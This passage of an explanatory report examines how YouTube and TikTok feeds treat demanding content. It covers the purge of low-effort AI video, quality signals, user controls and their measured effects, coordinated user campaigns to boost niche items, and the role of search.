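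### YouTube's action against low-effort video

According to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026), YouTube closed 16 channels in January 2026 that had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Shorts alone gets that many views in about 34 minutes, at the company's reported rate of 200 billion a day. YouTube later made a much broader effort, removing 130,000 low-quality channels in six months.

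YouTube has also been testing a survey in which viewers rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. The ratings could identify careless videos that keep people watching. Constantin reports doubts about how accurate the answers will be, and a concern that Google could use them to train its own video generators.

Some creators who run "faceless" channels, where the maker never appears on screen, complain that the campaign has harmed them too, although they say people make all their content. Constantin writes that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. Creators can see that their views have fallen but usually not why, so their complaints do not establish how common wrongful penalties are.

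Even a fairly good detector would probably make mistakes of this kind. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 faceless channels publish slop. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 9,000 channels correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so a third of its flags will be wrong. Lecturers have particular reason to worry, because a talk with slides, an animation and a calm voice may look and sound much like a generated video.

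The campaign could still help people who want demanding material. In Kapwing's test of TikTok, science, education and history were among the subjects with the most AI slop, so removing slop from similar subjects on YouTube would leave the engineer with fewer imitations to get past. It would not produce new bridge talks. Nor would a rule against slop favour a careful statistics course over a lazy talk show, since both can be original work by people.

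### Who decides what counts as quality?

YouTube relies on trained evaluators, who follow published guidelines, and on experts such as doctors to judge the quality of videos. To judge how authoritative a video is, the evaluators consider whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject requires and what reputation the speaker has. A model trained on their judgements scores every video on the service. YouTube uses these scores to promote videos about news and information, so a lecture on vaccines could benefit. Because reputation counts, a well-known professor has an advantage over an unknown engineer who understands the subject equally well.

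Other signals depend on the audience. Facebook has measured how varied a publisher's audience is, on the theory that a wide range of readers suggests trustworthiness. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have found this kind of signal useful. It could work against niche content, however, because the audience for a talk on cable corrosion may consist almost entirely of engineers. That risk depends largely on which differences the platform measures, since engineers may disagree about politics as much as anyone.

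LinkedIn comes closer to what viewers of demanding content need. It predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. This suggests that a platform can rank posts partly by something like informativeness when doing so suits the service's purpose. People visit LinkedIn partly to get better at their jobs, whereas many people open YouTube or TikTok to relax.

Companies are often reluctant to make such judgements openly. Cunningham describes engineers who regard clicks as proof of what people want and consider any other standard paternalistic. Facebook also feared accusations of political bias. In 2019 it dropped an update meant to favour "high quality" news. In documents quoted by Gizmodo, employees attribute decisions like this to fear of appearing to favour certain publishers. Cunningham says that in 2020 the company told engineers on its main feed to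 avoid words such as "quality" and "trust" and to refer only to what users preferred.

User surveys still depend on the company's judgement, because the company chooses the question. Platforms have tested different wordings and kept those whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former employees say that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers were related to its measures of misinformation. A company could look in the same way for a question whose answers matched a video's depth, such as whether the video taught the viewer something difficult, but it would first have to decide that depth was worth measuring.

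## What users can do to change their own feed

A viewer who wants deeper material can subscribe to channels, search, reject recommendations or switch to a different feed, even if the platform does not measure depth. These controls affect what she sees in quite different ways.

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Subscribing or following | Adds a creator's new videos to the candidates, and usually to a separate list |
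| Searching | Limits the candidates to videos that match the query |
| "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" | Gives the system a negative reaction to a video or channel |
| Deleting a video from the watch history | Takes away evidence that the system would use to predict interest |
| Time limit | Interrupts viewing without changing the ranking |
| Newest-first feed | Replaces predictions with the order of posting |
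| Feed without profiling | Ranks videos without using the viewer's history |
| Instructions in plain language | Selects videos that fit a written description |

YouTube, TikTok and Instagram let people follow creators, search and mark items as "not interested". TikTok users can also filter out videos by keyword or refresh the whole For You feed. Instagram has offered a newest-first feed of followed accounts since 2022. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer each feed in at least one version that does not rely on profiling.

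A feed without profiling would probably serve the retired engineer badly. If the system cannot use her interest in bridges, it has to rely more on what other people like, and in Spotify's experiment personalised podcast lists did much better than popular ones. A newest-first feed of accounts she follows will not introduce her to new lecturers.

### Setting the Shorts limit to zero

YouTube announced a daily time limit for the Shorts feed in October 2025, with a minimum of 15 minutes. According to MediaPost's *YouTube Lets Users Remove Shorts From Its Home Feed Via Timer Setting*, parents could set the limit to zero from January 2026, and YouTube later gave all users the same option. A zero limit removes Shorts from the feed in the mobile app, but Tom's Guide's *YouTube now lets you hide Shorts completely* reports that single clips may still appear in search results or recommendations. Android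 Authority's *Finally! YouTube now lets you turn off Shorts with a clever trick* reports that they can also appear among a viewer's subscriptions.

The option still existed in October 2026, when Oberoi (2026) reported in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts* that YouTube was also experimenting with opening the app directly into the Shorts feed for some users.

Setting a Shorts limit of zero may free some space on YouTube's home screen on the engineer's phone, though YouTube decides what fills it. The nurse could set a limit on a free morning, but according to YouTube's *Set a Shorts feed limit*, he could dismiss the reminder that appears when he reaches it. A limit that took a day to change would be harder for him to ignore. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people who set the limit watch more long videos or more of something else.

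### Asking for a feed in words

In May 2026 YouTube launched a "custom feed" in the United States (Thurrott, *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US*). A viewer types a request, such as "hour-long talks by engineers about why bridges failed", and gets a feed that stays at the top of the homepage. Instagram and X have been developing similar tools, according to Social Media Today.

This control could help the engineer more than any button for rejecting videos, because she can ask for something the feed has never shown her. YouTube says that videos watched in the custom feed are added to the viewer's ordinary watch history and may influence the main homepage. Watching bridge talks there for a few evenings could therefore provide the evidence of her interest that her usual feed lacked.

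The tool is still experimental and works only in English. Each viewer can have one custom feed at a time, and it expires after 30 days without use. According to PPC Land, people who have paused or deleted their watch and search history cannot use the tool. Viewers also have to describe what they want, which participants in Popowski and colleagues' study often did badly on their first attempt. There is no public test of whether the feed can distinguish a careful talk from a shallow one with the same title.

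### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

Researchers have tested the older controls more thoroughly. In its *Quantitative study*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons from December 2021 to June 2022. It randomly assigned 22,722 volunteers to six groups, using a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as a dislike. In the fifth group, the button secretly sent nothing, and the sixth group had no button. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos to see whether YouTube had later recommended videos similar to those a volunteer had rejected.

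In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious theme, then made 40 attempts to remove the theme, all by the same method. The researchers counted how many of the top ten homepage recommendations still matched the theme.

| Signal | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the theme's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
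|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The Mozilla percentages come from *Does this button work?*. According to Tubefilter (2022), the absolute rates of unwanted recommendations were 39% with no signal, 35% after a dislike or "not interested", and 28% after a deletion. These rates cover pairs of videos that were especially likely to be similar, so they do not mean that 39% of a typical feed was unwanted.

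The two studies' results differ most on "not interested", probably because the studies tested different behaviour. Liu and colleagues' accounts rejected the theme whenever it appeared and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers could keep watching similar videos, and those who rejected any rejected about five each. Mozilla also counted recommendations shown beside the video being watched, and Liu and colleagues found that no signal had a significant effect on those. The button may therefore work well on the homepage for someone who uses it persistently, but do little for someone who presses it occasionally.

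YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard of success. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The engineer might agree, since she does not want to lose all other talks on bridges when she rejects a dull one.

### What happens when a TikTok user goes back

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts, running the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

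1. An account searched for the subject and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest.
2. The researchers copied the account's For You history to new accounts. For the next 200 videos, some of these skipped everything, while others watched videos on the subject and then marked them "Not Interested".
3. Half of the accounts then went back to watching the subject for another 200 videos, while the others carried on rejecting it.

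In a separate test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personalisation.

When accounts that had skipped the subject started watching it again, the subject came back in 11 of 15 runs, meaning they saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping it. Among accounts that had used the button, it came back in only five of 15.

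Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reported that the signals worked "only temporarily". That goes further than the experiment did, because the accounts started watching the subject again when they stopped pressing the button. No test covered people who only stopped pressing it. If a person's interest in cooking has returned, a good feed should respond. The nurse's case is different, because he might reject clips in the morning and watch them that night. A system that treats his evening viewing as a change of mind will undo the choice he made on reflection.

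### Why few people press the buttons

Only about a third of the Mozilla volunteers with the new button ever rejected a video, even though they had installed an extension for this purpose. This is evidence against an argument a company could make, that people who disliked their feeds would use the controls.

But many people do not know the controls exist. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults, and 44% of those who answered did not know about YouTube's "not interested" button. Among people who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. Other people may be less likely to use it, since annoyed viewers are more likely to look for such a button. The controls also take effort to reach. Mozilla noted that rejecting a recommendation on YouTube took at least two clicks, and on TikTok the button is in the Share menu or appears after a long press on the video.

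People who want demanding material have another reason not to use these buttons: they can reject only what they are shown. The engineer may not object to any particular home repair video, but it bothers her that the bridge talks never appear, and no button on a home repair video lets her say so. Low use of the controls is therefore weak evidence of low demand, and item-level surveys would measure demand better.

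Rejecting videos is also a slow way to find better ones. Suppose a bridge talk ranks 300th for the engineer, and a fifth of the videos above it are about celebrities. If she removes them all, the talk rises only to about 240th. The videos that ranked just below them, which may be comedy, take their places on her screen. Her rejections are evidence that she dislikes celebrity news, but only weak evidence that she wants bridge talks, because millions of people with no interest in bridges also dislike celebrity news.

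### When other viewers lend a hand

People also try to influence each other's feeds. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation services and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect what others saw. They also use game theory to work out when such a campaign succeeds.

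In one model, a table describes how much each user likes each item. The service cannot learn every entry, so it bases its recommendations only on patterns in the table whose strength (singular value) is greater than a limit α. If the majority and the minority like completely different items, the service may keep all of the majority's patterns and none of the minority's. Everyone in the majority then gets a favourite item, while the minority gets popular items it does not want.

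Suppose 10,000 viewers divide equally among 100 popular programmes, and each viewer rates their favourite 10 and everything else 0. Four engineers rate a talk on bridges 10 and everything else 0. In this simple case, a pattern's strength is the rating multiplied by the square root of the number of fans, so each programme has a strength of 100 and the talk has a strength of 20. If α is 50, the service drops the talk.

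Now two fans of each programme, 200 people in all, agree to rate the talk at 5 although they have no interest in it. Fedorova and colleagues prove that the campaign succeeds if 5 is lower than every majority viewer's top rating and

α < √( min(σ², η²c + v) − η × √n × A ),

where

- σ is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern (100);
- η is the rating that the campaigners give the talk (5);
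- c is the number of campaigners (200);
- v is the sum of the squared ratings from the talk's real fans (400);
- n is the number of popular items (100);
- A is the highest total rating that the campaigners give to any one popular item (20).

The right-hand side is √(5,400 − 1,000), or about 66, which is above 50. The engineers now get the bridge talk, and everyone else still gets their favourite programme. If the campaigners rated the talk above their own favourites, the service could start recommending it to them too.

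The campaigners' tastes also need to vary. If all 200 were fans of the same two programmes, A would rise to 1,000 and the formula would no longer guarantee success, though the campaign might still work. The guarantee covers only people who like the chosen item and nothing else, so it excludes an engineer who also enjoys home repair videos. An extension of the model allows some overlap in tastes. Other minorities, such as fans of Byzantine coins, gain nothing from a campaign for content about bridges.

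Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to choose two books from a list of four. The campaign's participants were 80% of the readers who liked the 30 most popular books. Each added one book by a little-known author to their shelf and interacted with older work by one or more of the ten authors in the campaign.

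In 149 cases, a reader had chosen a book by one of these authors and the alternatives were by popular authors. The model recommended the chosen book in 47 of those cases without the campaign, and in 145 with the mildest version of it. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

This is a striking improvement, but no campaign for bridge talks is likely to recruit 80% of comedy fans. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work too, but did not test any. The model may also have learned to recommend the ten authors to almost anyone. That would hardly affect overall accuracy, since these authors' books would seldom be among the four choices for other readers.

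A company might welcome such a campaign, because the extra activity counts as engagement. But a group promoting clickbait could use the same method, and a service that guards against coordinated manipulation might block both campaigns.

### Is search enough for a determined viewer?

Someone who wants demanding material can ignore the recommendations. An engineer, for example, can search for "bridge failure lecture" at any hour, subscribe to the speakers she likes and watch their talks in order. Broadcast schedules never let her do this. On this view, complaints about feeds concern a convenience that anyone who cares enough can do without.

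Liu and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which YouTube's search results, unlike its recommendations, did not change with what an account had watched. A history full of home repair videos should therefore not push lectures down the engineer's search results. Other people's viewing still might, because YouTube has used watch time in search since 2012. YouTube is also testing Ask YouTube, a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language, with a limited number of American users.

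Searching and watching can also improve the feed itself. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, sports betting made up 1.5% of the For You feed for accounts that skipped everything, and 44.5% for accounts that searched for the subject and kept watching it. On YouTube, watching 40 videos on a theme raised its average share of the homepage from 7% to about 29%, and many of the new recommendations came from channels the account had never watched. But politics and sports betting have plenty of videos to recommend, and the simulated viewers of YouTube Shorts described earlier had much less success with narrow topics.

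The argument is weaker for TikTok. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, by researchers who have audited both services, contrasts YouTube, where people actively search and subscribe, with TikTok's For You feed, which the algorithm controls almost entirely. Even on YouTube, recommendations produced at least 70% of watch time, according to a 2018 statement by a YouTube executive quoted in Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*. With people watching a billion hours a day, up to 300 million hours still came from search, subscriptions and other routes, so those routes were well used. The figure is old, and it does not show how many people who relied on recommendations would rather have watched something else.

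Search works best for people who know what to ask for. The engineer would enjoy talks on dam inspection just as much, but may never think to search for them. The nurse knows which philosophy series he wants, but has to choose it again every evening with the clips a tap away. That choice was easier when a broadcaster showed a lecture at eight o'clock and there were only two or three alternatives on other channels. None of these tests of user controls shows whether people like him watched more demanding programmes as a result.

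Relying on search also affects what creators can afford to make. If only one in ten of the 20,000 viewers in the earlier example bothers to search for a bridge talk, the talk earns $40 instead of $400.
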